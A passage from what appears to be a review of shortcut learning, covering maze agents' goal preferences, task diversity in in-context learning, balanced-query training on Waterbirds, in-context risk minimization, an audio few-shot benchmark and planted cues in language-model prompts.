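The effect was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to favor red objects more strongly. But it favored crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, presumably because red was already enough to find the goal. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. The order of training also mattered in these cases, but made little difference when the goals shared no features.

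Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict such preferences from an agent's training history alone. Instead of simulating the network's 4.8 million weights, it simulates 10 numbers, w, as many as there are colors and shapes. The predicted value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features, with 1 for each one it has and 0 for the others. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, describes how quickly agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. An object with value v has a predicted probability of e^v/(1 + e^v) of being reached when it is the only one in the maze.

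For each stage of training, the method adjusts w step by step to make the agent more likely to reach the goal. A second term in the objective, with strength τ, keeps the probability from approaching 100%. Without distracting objects, the adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If w was w₀ before the stage, it ends up near

w = w₀ + [ (1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ.

The fraction is the goal's missing value divided by a measure of how strongly its features respond to training. A simplified case shows how this accounts for the observations. Suppose that agents learn all features equally fast, that no feature affects another, that all values start at zero and that 1/τ is 2:

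| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, training on red crosses leaves the values of blue and diamond unchanged. In the third, red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, so red and cross need to gain only 1 more between them, and each gains half of that. Red ends up stronger and cross weaker than in the first row. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of diamond and cross, which is the order effect.

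Fitting S and the method's two other constants to the data takes 57 numbers in total for all 298 agents. The loss below measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones (lower is better).

| Prediction method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training counts | 0.204 |
| No feature affects another | 0.177 |
| All stages count, but not their order | 0.153 |
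| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

Earlier stages clearly matter, but knowing their order makes the predictions barely more accurate. Overfitting doesn't seem to be a serious problem, since the loss was 0.153 on held-out training histories. When the researchers fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents, the loss was 0.185, about half of what equal probabilities would give.

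In 87.71% of cases, again leaving out near-ties, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Accuracy was 79.03% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded. This second figure is probably the fairer one to compare with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which are based on each agent's own choices. Each agent was trained from only one random seed, and all used the same small convolutional network, so it's hard to know how well the method would work for other networks or for goals that don't divide neatly into features.

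### Shape or color

On average, these agents relied more on shape than on color. This seems to contradict the earlier maze experiment, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The fitted matrix helps to explain the difference. It gives each feature a strength, and a stronger feature accounts for more of what the agent learns about a goal. For the colors and shapes used as training goals, the strengths were:

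| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The general preference for shape thus has exceptions. Red is a weaker cue than the cross shape but a stronger one than the diamond shape, so the agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while the agent trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red objects. Black was also the color of the maze walls, which would make it a poor cue for finding objects.

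The choice of the yellow gem could be another such case, if a diagonal line is a weak shape or yellow a strong color in those mazes. The earlier experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it tested only one pair of objects, and its agents used a different network. Training agents on lines and gems in several colors would be a better test. For now, it seems unsafe to assume that convolutional networks generally favor either shape or color, since their preference can depend on the particular shape and color.

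## Training networks to infer the right feature from context

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one rule and kept using it, even where it stopped working. Another approach is to train a network on many tasks in which different features determine the answer, so that it learns to infer from a few examples which feature to use. This is a form of meta-learning, and it can produce a network capable of in-context learning.

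A training sequence for such a network contains labeled examples followed by a query:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁.

The network has to predict the query's label. Suppose the label 1 means "cow" in half of the training sequences and "grass" in the other half. A cow on sand then has the label 1 in some sequences and 0 in others, so no fixed rule can do well on both kinds of sequence. But the network can work out which meaning applies from one labeled photograph of a cow on sand earlier in the sequence, so training rewards it for using that photograph.

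If the label 1 means "cow" in every sequence, the network can do equally well by ignoring the examples and storing the rule in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. It is then an ordinary classifier with an unusually long input, and it can learn a shortcut just as other classifiers do.

### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many tasks a network needs to train on before it can learn new ones from context. They used linear regression because they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a list w of eight numbers. Each example has an input x, also eight numbers, and a target y equal to w·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A transformer received up to 16 examples from one task and predicted each target from the examples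 before it and the current input. They drew M tasks at random, trained the transformer only on those, and tested it on new ones.

They compared the transformer with two ideal procedures. A memorizing procedure assumes that w must be one of the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ).

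A general procedure, *ridge regression*, allows any w:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs so far and y the targets. In a one-dimensional illustration, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3 and the new task is w = 5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 5, the memorizing procedure estimates 3, and it will never get any closer. Ridge regression estimates 4, and after four such examples 4.7.

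The memorizing procedure has the lowest possible training loss, because training contains only the tasks it memorizes. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like this procedure and did poorly on new tasks. With more, it moved toward ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues found that the effect of extra training reverses at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer behave more like the memorizing procedure when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and more like ridge regression when it was above. Adding data without adding tasks can therefore make a network worse at learning from context.

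The threshold value applies only to this setup. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and the threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension of the problem doubled. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate. When the smaller transformer was trained on too few tasks, it first approached ridge regression and later turned back toward memorizing. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before it turned back.

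Later studies support the general pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same move from memorizing to generalizing in several kinds of task. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many. The training loss falls in both cases. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a second threshold, above which a network that has learned the general procedure never goes on to memorize.

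### Many tasks or different tasks

A million nearly identical tasks are not very diverse, so the similarity of the tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied similarity separately. Each task was again a list of numbers for linear regression, in this case ten numbers, which they treated as a direction in space. They trained each transformer only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested it on all directions, including nearly opposite ones.

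When the training angles were below about 120°, the transformer did well on new tasks inside the training range and worse outside it. Above 120°, it did about equally well inside and outside that range. The transition moved to about 135° when the targets were noisy.

In ten dimensions, however, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a given one, so these networks had only the remaining 6% or so to cover. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transition stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where only 75% of directions lie within that angle.

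Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers with different angles and numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. They found three outcomes:

- With too few tasks, the network learned in its weights and failed on all new tasks.
- With many similar tasks, it learned new tasks from context, but only within the training range.
- With many tasks over a wide range, it learned tasks outside that range too.

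The middle outcome is easy to mistake for the last one, because in both the network does well on new tasks of the same kind as those in training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), which defines diversity differently, also concludes that diversity can let a network handle tasks that could not have appeared in training.

Some evidence suggests that more diverse training tasks do not help. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, compared eight ways of choosing training tasks for six meta-learning methods, mostly in image classification. Much more varied tasks than usual gave no significant overall benefit and sometimes did harm, while repeating a handful of tasks worked about as well as sampling new ones. But when they repeated the same classes, they shuffled the labels so that the network could not simply memorize them.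 Five classes can be labeled in 120 different orders, so the network trained on more than a handful of distinct tasks.

None of these regression tasks contains a spurious feature, so the thresholds show when a network starts to use its context, but not whether it will pick the right feature from it.

### Interventions and shared confounders

A network is more likely to find the right feature if it can run experiments. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on thousands of five-variable systems, each with different causal links. One variable was hidden and could be a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two other variables correlated. In each episode, the agent had four steps to gather information about a new system, for instance by setting a variable to 5 and observing the others. The environment then set one variable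 to −5, and the agent chose a variable and earned its value.

The researchers fixed the weights and tested the agents on 408 systems whose structures were absent from training. When a hidden confounder affected the variable set to −5, agents that could intervene earned significantly more than agents that could only observe. Across all systems, the difference was marginal. Agents that chose their own interventions also did better than agents that intervened at random. A network can learn a procedure for separating causes from correlations, at least in small linear systems much like those it trained on.

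Training on many tasks will not expose a spurious feature that all of them share. For example, a set of medical tasks might cover many diseases, with sicker patients coming from the same hospital in every task. McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning Not to Learn*, shows that extra information about a task can then make matters worse. In the artificial data, y is the label, z is a spurious feature that is correlated with it, and b is an offset that differs between tasks. The network receives two measurements:

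x₁ = b + 3y − z + a lot of noise, x₂ = b + 3y + z + very little noise.

Adding them cancels z, so their sum is the reliable cue. But x₂ alone is much less noisy and predicts y well as long as z is correlated with y. If the network doesn't have b, the varying offset blurs x₂. Supplying b makes x₂, and therefore the shortcut, more precise. In the experiment, supplying b improved predictions in the training environment but made them much worse in new ones.

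McConnell's remedy reweights the training data so that z no longer predicts y, and penalizes the network for representing z. With this remedy, supplying b helped in both settings. However, someone must record z during training, and all the tests used artificial data.

Tasks can also interfere with each other when they have no spurious feature in common. In *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) trained a network on one image task and then another, and divided its loss on the second task by that of a network trained only on the second. For some pairs of tasks this ratio was above 1, so training on the first task had made the network worse at the second. They attribute this to "task confounders", which arise when the labels of two tasks happen to be correlated and a network that learns both uses features of one to predict the other. They prove that this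 happens for a simple pair of tasks, but the ratios don't show that it caused the higher losses in the image experiments. Training on the first task could also have left the network with worse starting weights for the second.

### Two failures of the usual training sequence

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to train a network to learn an image classification task from context while ignoring the task's spurious feature. They began with the Waterbirds dataset. A frozen DINOv2 encoder turned each image into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a transformer with 80 million parameters received sequences of these embeddings and their labels. Each sequence had 512 labeled examples, and about 10% of those in each class showed the bird against the wrong background. The researchers built all two million sequences from the same few thousand training images.

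The standard method, called naive in the paper, trains the transformer to predict every label in the sequence from what came before it. This failed in two ways. First, the transformer did not use the context. Its worst-group accuracy on test images fell from 87.0% with 4 labeled examples to 84.8% with 512. A landbird had the same label in every sequence, so the transformer could store the rule in its weights.

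The transformer's other failure was relying on the background. In each training sequence, the image to be classified came from the same skewed data as the examples, so the background helped predict its label, and training did not penalize using it. The transformer did considerably better on test images with matching backgrounds than on the others.

### Permuted embeddings and hidden queries

Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the order of the 768 numbers in each embedding to stop the transformer from storing the rule. They used the same random order for all the images in a sequence and a new order for the next sequence. A number that helps identify a waterbird might be 17th in one sequence and 402nd in the next, so the transformer has to learn from the labeled examples which numbers matter. This turns one dataset into an enormous number of tasks, although they all involve the same birds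 and backgrounds.

This worked, and worst-group accuracy with the naive sequence now rose from 70.9% with 4 examples to 92.6% with 512. The researchers had also tried rotating the embeddings, which mixes their values instead of reordering them. Generating a new rotation for every sequence was too slow, and with 10,000 stored rotations the transformer could still memorize to some extent.

To penalize the shortcut, they kept the labeled examples skewed but drew the queries, the images the transformer had to classify, equally from all four groups. The background predicts the label only in the examples, so a transformer that relies on it misclassifies queries, and training corrects those errors. This imitates the intended use, in which someone has skewed training data and needs a classifier that works without the correlation.

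Putting one balanced query at the end of a sequence is not enough. If the transformer also has to predict the labels of the skewed examples along the way, it still benefits from the shortcut there. Training only on the final query avoids this but wastes most of the sequence, since 512 examples then provide just one prediction to learn from. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore inserted a balanced query after every labeled example:

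x₁, y₁, q₁, x₂, y₂, q₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, qₙ.

The transformer predicts only the labels of the queries. These extra images must not affect anything else in the sequence, because they would not be there in real use. A transformer combines information from different parts of its input through *attention*, and an *attention mask* specifies which parts, or *tokens*, each token may use. In this mask, every token can use itself and all earlier examples and labels, but no token can use another query. For two examples, the arrangement is:

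| Token | Position number | Tokens it can use |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | x₁ |
| y₁ | 1 | x₁, y₁ |
| q₁ | 2 | x₁, y₁, q₁ |
| x₂ | 2 | x₁, y₁, x₂ |
| y₂ | 3 | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ |
| q₂ | 4 | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, q₂ |

Queries also don't count toward the position numbers. Both q₁ and x₂ have position 2, since each would come right after y₁ if the other were missing. One pass through the sequence therefore gives the same predictions as n separate sequences with 1, 2, …, n labeled examples and one query each.

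On Waterbirds, balanced queries gave no further benefit once the embeddings were permuted. The earlier probes indicated that the background is a weak cue in DINOv2 embeddings. To make it a strong cue in Waterbirds-severe, the researchers take a fixed vector as long as the average embedding, add it to the embeddings of images with one kind of background, and subtract it from those with the other. A linear probe can then identify the background perfectly.

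The following are worst-group accuracies with 512 labeled examples. ERM and GroupDRO each train a new classifier on those examples. The nearest-neighbor method copies the label of the most similar example.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 84.8% | 82.0% | 26.2% | 84.1% |
| Naive, permuted | 92.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% | 87.5% |
| Balanced queries | 86.9% | 82.1% | 27.5% | 86.9% |
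| Balanced queries, permuted | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.5% | 87.7% |
| ERM | 88.5% | 75.7% | 49.9% | 87.6% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 87.2% |
| Nearest neighbor | 93.4% | 71.2% | 37.8% | 86.5% |

On Waterbirds-severe and CelebA, the transformer needed both changes, and with both it beat every other method. Harutyunyan and colleagues also report an advantage on MultiNLI, but the transformer was only 0.2 points ahead of ERM there, which is less than the variation between training runs.

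The comparison favors the transformer, which had trained on millions of sequences from the same dataset, using group labels to balance the queries. ERM and GroupDRO had only the 512 examples. To check whether the permuted transformer had memorized the task, the researchers randomly rotated the embeddings at test time. Its accuracy barely changed, but it could still have learned something more general about this dataset, such as which kind of feature to ignore.

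### What the learned procedure transfers to

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the transformer trained on Waterbirds with both changes on other tasks. When there was no spurious feature, it could tell apart pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 examples, and pairs of amphibian and mammal classes with 98.5% accuracy after 512. When the researchers swapped the two Waterbirds labels, its worst-group accuracy fell by only about 5 points, so it was inferring the meaning of the labels from the context.

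On Waterbirds-severe, the same transformer classified 100% of majority-group images correctly and 0% of minority-group images. It followed the added background signal on every image, though it had learned to ignore the images' ordinary backgrounds.

In another test, the background was the label and the bird was the spurious feature. If the transformer had learned a general way to resist spurious features, it should have ignored the bird, but worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. Even when bird and background were uncorrelated in the examples, overall accuracy was 58.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes also recovered less and less information about the background from later layers. The transformer had apparently learned to discard the background specifically, whatever the examples indicated. Because the embeddings were permuted, it must have recognized the background from some property that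 reordering preserves, perhaps the way the numbers in the embeddings vary together.

The researchers then trained on many tasks drawn from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, with 191 classes for training and 48 for testing. Each sequence used a random pair of classes, which allows about 18,000 combinations. To create a spurious feature, they randomly chose up to 199 of the 768 numbers representing each image. For 10% of the examples in each class, they replaced these numbers with those of an image from the other class. The chosen numbers then matched the label in 90% of the labeled examples but only half of the queries.

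With this variety, the transformer learned from context to some extent even without permutation. Supplying the group of each example along with its label helped further. Replacing a quarter of the queries with copies of earlier examples also helped, because the transformer could answer these by finding the earlier example and repeating its label. This encouraged it to look back through the context, and it started to improve after about 3,000 training steps instead of 10,000.

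On the unseen iNaturalist classes, its accuracy on minority groups was 99.1% with 400 examples, only slightly above ERM's 98.4%. The naive sequence with permuted embeddings reached 98.2%, so the artificial spurious features did little to mislead the models.

The next table shows how well the procedure transferred to Waterbirds, measured by worst-group accuracy with 256 labeled examples. All the transformers in the table received group labels and the copied queries.

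| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the same dataset, permuted | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Transformer trained on iNaturalist, permuted | 92.2% | 2.3% |
| Transformer trained on iNaturalist, not permuted | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| ERM | 88.1% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | 89.8% | 78.6% |

The transformer trained on iNaturalist did as well on Waterbirds as one trained on Waterbirds itself, even though backgrounds were never a spurious feature in its training. On Waterbirds-severe, it failed almost completely. When the researchers varied the strength of the added signal, the transformer kept working until the signal was about 40% as long as an average embedding.

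Harutyunyan and colleagues could not explain why permutation, which helped on Waterbirds, was so harmful here. A transformer trained without it may have stored which of the 768 numbers usually describe animals, which would have limited the damage. With permutation, the transformer depended entirely on the context, where the added signal was by far the clearest cue and was right 90% of the time.

Training tasks can be diverse even when their spurious features are similar. The iNaturalist sequences varied greatly in their classes and in which numbers were spurious, but every spurious feature was a limited set of numbers with values taken from real images. The signal in Waterbirds-severe is much stronger and changes the whole embedding. The result resembles the middle outcome in the regression experiments, where a network trained on many similar tasks could learn new ones only within the range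 it had trained on. The natural next step would be to train on spurious features of many kinds and strengths, which Harutyunyan and colleagues recommend but did not try.

If the context comes from one environment and has no group labels, it may not contain enough information to tell a core feature from a spurious one, as in the two worlds of Lin and colleagues. No amount of training removes this limit. In such cases, a network can only apply an assumption from its earlier training about what spurious features look like.

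### Unlabeled examples from the current environment

A network can also use context to identify its environment. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) proposes *in-context risk minimization* (ICRM), which gives a network unlabeled examples from the environment it is working in. When the network has to read a handwritten character, for instance, its context could be other characters by the same writer. Even without labels, these show how the writer forms letters.

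In each training step, the method picks one environment, draws t examples from it and minimizes

Σⱼ loss( h(xⱼ; x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), yⱼ ).

The network h predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs, but not the earlier labels. At test time, inputs arrive one by one from a new environment, and each becomes context for those that follow. Like IRM, the method needs environment labels for training, but it is meant to find the best rule for the current environment rather than one rule for all environments.

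Gupta and colleagues prove several results about the ideal predictor for this objective:

- With no context, it is the same as the predictor that ERM would give.
- With a long enough context from a training environment, its loss approaches that of the best predictor for that environment, provided that the context reveals what is relevant about the environment.
- Under further conditions, even one example of context helps, and each additional one helps more.
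- In some new environments, an in-context procedure can make the best possible predictions.

The last result assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster of features. Unlabeled examples can reveal where the two clusters are, but not which label goes with which cluster. The procedure assigns the labels by comparing the clusters with those in the training environments. This works if the new environment is closer to one of the training environments than to any training environment with its labels swapped. The proof shows that such a procedure exists, but doesn't show that training will find it.

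In the experiments, the researchers compared ICRM with ERM on four image benchmarks. The last column is for a version that trained with contexts mixed from all environments. Average accuracies in new environments were:

| Benchmark | Environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 examples | Mixed training contexts, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
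| Rotated MNIST | Angles of digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Types of image damage | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

ICRM did better than ERM on all four datasets, but only the first two results fit the theory. On FEMNIST, providing 100 characters by the same writer as context raised accuracy by 9 points, and most of this gain disappeared when training mixed the writers. On Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C, almost all of the improvement appeared without any context, and mixing the environments made no difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context gave the network a better image encoder. That may be right, but a better encoder isn't adaptation to a new environment, and under their theorem ICRM should have no advantage over ERM without context.

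The benchmarks also don't test the main worry about this method, which is that the best rule for an environment may be a shortcut. In the colored digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, shape and color point to the same label in 65% and 70% of images in the two training environments, compared with 30% in the test environment. A long context of unlabeled digits would therefore reveal that something had changed. But color predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so a network trained by ICRM would learn to follow color in each, and nothing in training would teach it to switch to shape when the agreement dropped to 30%. To learn that, it would need at least one training environment in which color was the worse guide. Gupta and colleagues warn that in-context learners might "zoom in" on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in certain environments.

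### Few-shot learning of sounds

In *few-shot classification*, a network has to recognize new classes from a few labeled examples of each, so a background that those examples share can easily become a shortcut. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, May 2026) is a benchmark for this problem in audio. Each clip mixes a target sound, such as coughing, with an unrelated background sound 8 decibels quieter, such as a vacuum cleaner. Each class of target sound had four possible backgrounds. Annotators removed mixtures in which the sounds were hard to tell apart or one drowned out the other, which left 16,378 of 50,116.

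In the matched test, the labeled examples and the queries of a class have the same backgrounds. In the shifted test, the queries have backgrounds that can also occur with other classes. For example, if the labeled coughs have a vacuum cleaner in the background and the labeled pig noises have church bells, a query might combine coughing with church bells.

The researchers tested about 30 methods on small networks and 11 on large pretrained audio encoders with frozen weights. The table lists accuracy with five labeled examples per class, first for matched and then for shifted backgrounds. ResNet-12 is a small network, CLAP was trained on sounds paired with text, and Qwen2-Audio-7B is a language model that accepts audio.

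| Method | ResNet-12 | CLAP | Qwen2-Audio-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 79.3%, 68.9% | 95.3%, 87.0% | 94.7%, 85.0% |
| Baseline | 79.4%, 68.6% | 95.5%, 87.0% | 93.8%, 84.5% |
| Baseline++ | 76.2%, 65.0% | 95.3%, 86.6% | 94.9%, 84.5% |
| DN4 | 84.1%, 78.4% | 95.0%, 85.9% | 92.7%, 83.0% |
| BPA | 78.7%, 73.3% | 96.4%, 86.9% | 95.8%, 83.5% |
| Proto-LP | 60.8%, 57.7% | 97.4%, 95.7% | 98.2%, 96.7% |

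The prototype method averages the embeddings of the labeled examples in each class and assigns a query to the class with the nearest average. With CLAP, it misclassified 4.7% of matched queries and 13.0% of shifted ones. Larger encoders were more accurate overall, but with most methods their accuracy still fell by at least 8 points when the backgrounds changed.

A further test helps confirm that the backgrounds were responsible. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from the queries, accuracy was higher than with shifted backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. Queries without backgrounds should have been the easiest to recognize, so the methods must have been using the matching backgrounds as a cue.

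More labeled examples made the problem worse. With a four-layer network, the shift lowered the prototype method's score by 2.3 points with one example per class and by 10.8 points with five. Extra examples normally help a classifier average out irrelevant details, but these all came from the same few backgrounds. With one example per class, a few methods on the four-layer network did slightly better on shifted backgrounds, though by less than the margin of error, so Abu Ayoub and colleagues' conclusion that every method has a gap for any number of examples is too strong.

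They attribute the gap to the geometry of the embeddings. They argue that a background mostly changes an embedding's length, not its direction, so a method that compares lengths mistakes a new background for a new class. The results for the large encoders don't fit this explanation very well. Baseline++ compares only directions, yet its accuracy fell by about as much as that of Baseline, which also depends on length.

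Proto-LP dropped only 1.7 points with CLAP and 1.5 with Qwen2-Audio-7B. It classifies all the queries together and spreads labels from the labeled sounds to similar unlabeled ones, so like ICRM, it uses unlabeled examples from the new conditions. BPA also processes the queries together but dropped 9.5 and 12.3 points, so access to these examples is not enough to prevent a large drop. Proto-LP also needs an encoder that already groups similar sounds closely. With ResNet-12, its drop was small, but its accuracy was the lowest in the table.

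The small networks trained mainly on tasks with matched backgrounds, the same flaw that Harutyunyan and colleagues found in the naive sequence. Using the background helped the networks on every training query. Training the networks on queries with shifted backgrounds would test whether balanced queries work for sounds as well as images.

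## Shortcuts in the prompts of pretrained language models

The transformers in the previous section learned from context because researchers trained them on sequences built for that purpose. Large language models acquire a similar ability from pretraining on ordinary text. If the labeled examples in a prompt contain a shortcut, the model may follow it, even though its weights do not change.

### Planted cues

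In the basic experiment, researchers add a cue to the examples so that two rules explain the labels equally well. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, and the word "water" ends every positive one:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. Water | Positive |
| The plot makes no sense. | Negative |
| Beautifully acted throughout. Water | Positive |
| I left after an hour. | Negative |

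A model could label these reviews by sentiment or by checking for "water". To find out which rule it uses, the researchers give it a negative review with the word added, such as "A dull and lazy sequel. Water". The model will answer "negative" if it uses sentiment and "positive" if it checks for "water".

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this experiment on two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, a family of open models. The planted cue was either a single word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." With the single-word cue, the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the cue must have determined many of the answers. Adding the cue only to the examples or only to the test reviews changed accuracy by a few points, so the cue did not make the reviews much harder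 to read.

The cue had a large effect even when it appeared in only one of eight examples. A less obvious cue, such as a Shakespearean writing style, also worked, and could more easily occur by accident than a stray "water". Choosing the examples that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews did not solve the problem.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

The best-known conclusion of this study was that larger models rely more on planted cues. The following figures for OPT are averages over its four classification datasets:

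| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with planted word | Drop with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The trend comes mostly from the largest model's results with the planted word. When the cue was a sentence, model size made little difference. Tang and colleagues also report the trend for information extraction tasks, but their OPT results don't support this. When the task was to find a film director's name, the planted word lowered the accuracy of the smallest OPT model by 15.6 points and that of the largest by 6.6. The comparison between the two GPT-2 models is also weak evidence, because the smaller one's accuracy on the reviews was close to chance even without a cue.

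Still, the conclusion became widely accepted. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Song, Li and colleagues cite several studies that support it. They suggest as an explanation that larger models are better at learning new relations between inputs and labels from a prompt, which would include spurious ones.

Later results are less consistent. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) made length the cue by building prompts from the longest available examples of one class and the shortest of the other. Models then did worse on inputs whose length didn't match their class. Reliance on length had no consistent relation to model size across OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The effect generally appeared at about 8 examples and grew with more, whereas Tang and colleagues found that additional examples weakened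 the effect of a planted sentence. One possible reason is that a planted sentence is noticeable in a single example, while a difference in length is noticeable only across several.

No published results seem to repeat the planted-word experiment across sizes of a 2025 or 2026 model family. The closest recent evidence is in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which tested vision-language models on images that combine cues for different objects, such as a picture of one object with the name of another written across it. Across the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the share of answers that followed the picture varied from 29% to 97%. For most pairs of cues, both the strength and the direction of the preference changed between models, even within a family. The models had these preferences before they received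 any examples, so the results don't directly test whether larger models learn planted cues more readily. But together with the results on length, they make it hard to defend a general rule that larger models take more shortcuts.

### Examples that fit two rules

The planted word was meaningless, so using it was clearly a mistake, but in many prompts both rules are reasonable. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt in which every positive film review has the label 1 and every negative restaurant review has the label 0. The labels could refer to sentiment or to topic. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because the sentiment rule labels it 1 and the topic rule labels it 0.

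They prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 such examples and tested them on 1,200 inputs for which the rules disagreed. Each rule's score is the share of answers that match it, so 50% means no preference. Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length, punctuation and particular words. On MultiNLI and a set of yes-or-no questions, the original version, davinci, tended to follow superficial features such as shared words. The other version, text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions, usually followed the standard task.

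The researchers then tried to make the models use the less usual feature, such as topic instead of sentiment. The table lists how often the models used that feature, averaged over features and datasets.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Label words that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
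| An explanation after each example that names the feature | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half of the examples contradict the usual rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, the less usual rule fits all 16 examples and the usual rule fits only 8, yet text-davinci-002 followed the less usual rule in barely half of its answers. It apparently favored the task that was more likely in general. This helps when the user wants the usual task, but it makes the model hard to correct with examples when the user wants something else.

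The effect of descriptive labels and instructions also depended on the feature. On MultiNLI, labels that named the source of the text, such as government documents or fiction, raised text-davinci-002's use of that feature from 28.7% to 95.5%. Neither descriptive labels nor instructions helped when the feature was word overlap.

These models are now several generations old, but newer ones still learn more from examples that rule out alternative rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with examples that identify one rule, using models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. The latter gave higher accuracy on both tasks tested, and their advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Choosing a few informative examples is therefore better than adding more ambiguous ones.

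Examples in the prompt can also help when a model comes to rely on a spurious feature as it reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models had to predict grades from data that included spurious features. Without examples, Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, and so did OpenAI's o3 in some of the tests. A few examples removed this decline for the Claude models and o3, but not for the smaller o3-mini.

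For images, examples seem to be much less effective. Gavrikov and colleagues gave vision-language models five examples whose answers followed a chosen cue, and this almost never worked. In one test, Gemma-4-12B had to choose between two objects, one above the other. Without examples, it chose the top object 69% of the time. It chose the top object 8% of the time when the examples favored the top, and the bottom object 93% of the time when they favored the bottom. Both sets of examples therefore made the model choose the top object less often.

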